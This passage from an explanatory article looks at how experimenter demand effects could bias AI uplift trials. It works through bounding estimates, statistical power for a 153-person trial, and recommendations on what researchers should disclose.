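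Nobody observes the natural results, so the assumption about them can't be tested directly. De Quidt and colleagues compared their cues with five earlier dictator-game studies that had changed features such as participants' anonymity. Those changes reduced giving by an average of about 21%. With the weak cue, participants pushed to give less gave 17% less than those pushed to give more, and the difference was 42% with the strong cue. If demand caused all of the earlier reductions, the weak cue's effect was slightly too small to cover their average. This is a rough check, because anonymity probably affects generosity in other ways too.

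#### Later tests and criticisms

The opposite requests in Winichakul and colleagues' experiments also tested whether demand could hide a real effect. One of their lottery tickets had a one in ten chance of winning $10, so it was worth $1 on average. People usually overvalue such tickets, and undergraduates still valued this one at $1.74 when the researchers had asked them to give lower values. The requests did not eliminate or reverse any of the three effects the team expected from earlier research.

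That is reassuring about the direction of an effect, which Winichakul and colleagues consider the main thing economists want to know. Developers deciding whether to release a model also need to know the effect's size, because an uplift of 3 points and one of 18 may call for different safeguards.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no change in behavior. It included a dictator game that followed earlier work on demand, in which the weak cue had changed giving by 0.24 standard deviations. Bounds that are narrow in one study may therefore be wider in another, even with a similar task.

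The World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*, a blog post on the method, cautions that standard deviations can be a poor guide to whether an effect is modest. For example, if performance follows a bell curve and 40% of people succeed, an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations raises the success rate to 45%, which is half of a 10-point uplift.

De Quidt and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that bounding works well when some concern about demand effects remains despite good design. But most of the evidence for bounding comes from short tasks, and nobody has shown that the bounds hold for weeks of skilled laboratory work.

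Researchers who want a single estimate instead of bounds can give both groups the same cue, for example by telling everyone that they expect people to work harder than usual. This should make the groups' beliefs more alike. In the key-pressing experiment, these estimates differed from the ordinary one by less than 10%. But the same belief may still affect the groups differently, for example if controls have more room to improve.

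### What a modest shift would do to an uplift trial

The meta-analysis of experiments that told participants the hypothesis found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations. Suppose again that success depends on an underlying level of performance that follows a bell curve, and that 40% of controls are above the level needed. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, improving every control by 0.21 standard deviations gives a success rate of

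Φ(−0.25 + 0.21) = Φ(−0.04) ≈ 48%

If 50% of the AI group and 40% of the controls succeed, the measured uplift is 10 points. Raising the controls' rate by about 8 points would reduce the measured uplift to about 2 points, while lowering it by the same amount, to 32%, would increase the measured uplift to about 18 points.

The figure of 0.21 may not apply to an uplift trial, because many of the psychology experiments behind it measured responses that people can change at will. The calculation shows only how large the error would be if the figure did apply.

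To illustrate possible bounds under the same assumption, suppose that cues push each group up and down by equal amounts and that the two halves end up 0.21 standard deviations apart.

| | Pushed up | Natural | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 54.2% | 50% | 45.8% |
| Control group | 44.1% | 40% | 36.0% |

The lower bound is 45.8 − 44.1, or about 2 points. The upper bound is 54.2 − 36.0, or about 18 points. Even a modest response to the cues leaves a range from almost no uplift to nearly twice the true uplift.

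### The number of participants needed

Those bounds also ignore random error, which is large in a trial the size of Active Site's. Suppose researchers divide N people equally among the four combinations of AI or no AI and upward or downward cue. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, each subgroup's average has a variance of 4/N.

The overall effect of AI compares one half of the participants with the other, so its standard error is

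2/√N = 2/√153 ≈ 0.16

To learn whether the cue changes the effect of AI, researchers must compare two differences:

(AI − control, with an upward cue) − (AI − control, with a downward cue)

This quantity, called the interaction, combines the random error of all four subgroups. Its standard error is twice as large:

4/√N = 4/√153 ≈ 0.32

An interaction of 0.21 would be about two-thirds of its standard error. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the trial would have about a 10% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 2,850 people, nearly 19 times as many as Active Site recruited. A non-significant interaction in a trial of 153 people therefore would not show that demand is harmless.

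Estimating the bounds precisely would also take a larger trial, because each bound compares only two subgroups of about 38 people each. With the success rates in the example, each bound would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

Testing the cues in a separate, shorter study would be more practical. Researchers could ask several thousand people to plan a harmless procedure online, with or without AI, and grade the plans, though they would have to assume that the cues affect laboratory work in the same way. Alternatively, they could include identical cues in several uplift trials and pool the data. Either approach would avoid telling beginners in one small laboratory trial to expect failure, or encouraging them to rush.

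### What to disclose

Readers can judge these reactions only if researchers describe what participants heard, saw and reported. Klein and his co-authors checked for such information in 176 studies from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and 170 from *Psychological Science*. Most of the laboratory studies didn't make clear whether an experimenter was present during the session. Many of the studies gave no information about how researchers had presented them to participants, even though Klein's team counted a bare mention of informed consent as such information.

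Most studies also did not report asking participants what they knew or suspected about the study's purpose, even when the researchers had deceived them. Only a small minority of studies without deception reported asking. Some researchers may have asked but left it out because journals limit space. The volumes are from 2005 and 2011, so current practice may be better.

Klein and his co-authors recommend describing what experimenters and participants knew and could expect, how participants were rewarded, and whether other people were nearby. They also recommend reporting the content of debriefings, because "we used a funnel debriefing" leaves out the questions asked. They object to the passive voice in method sections because "participants were instructed" omits who gave the instructions.

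For an uplift trial, a useful report would include:

- the exact wording of the recruitment notice, consent form and instructions, and what each group knew about the other
- which staff knew the groups, what result they expected, and how much contact they had with each group
- the pay rules, including whether controls could earn as much as the AI group
- every question about aims, expectations and effort, with the date of each relative to the draw
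- the answers by group, including how many people did not answer
- attempts, hours, dropout and rule-breaking by group
- any cues the researchers added on purpose, with the size of the response and its confidence interval

Researchers should also say which of these analyses they planned beforehand. With a dozen questionnaire items, two groups and several weeks of answers, some differences will by chance look like rivalry or discouragement.

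Klein and his co-authors suggest putting the details online when a journal has no room for them. Researchers running a misuse trial may have good reason to withhold parts of the laboratory protocol, but they can usually publish the recruitment notice and questionnaires without helping anyone build a weapon.
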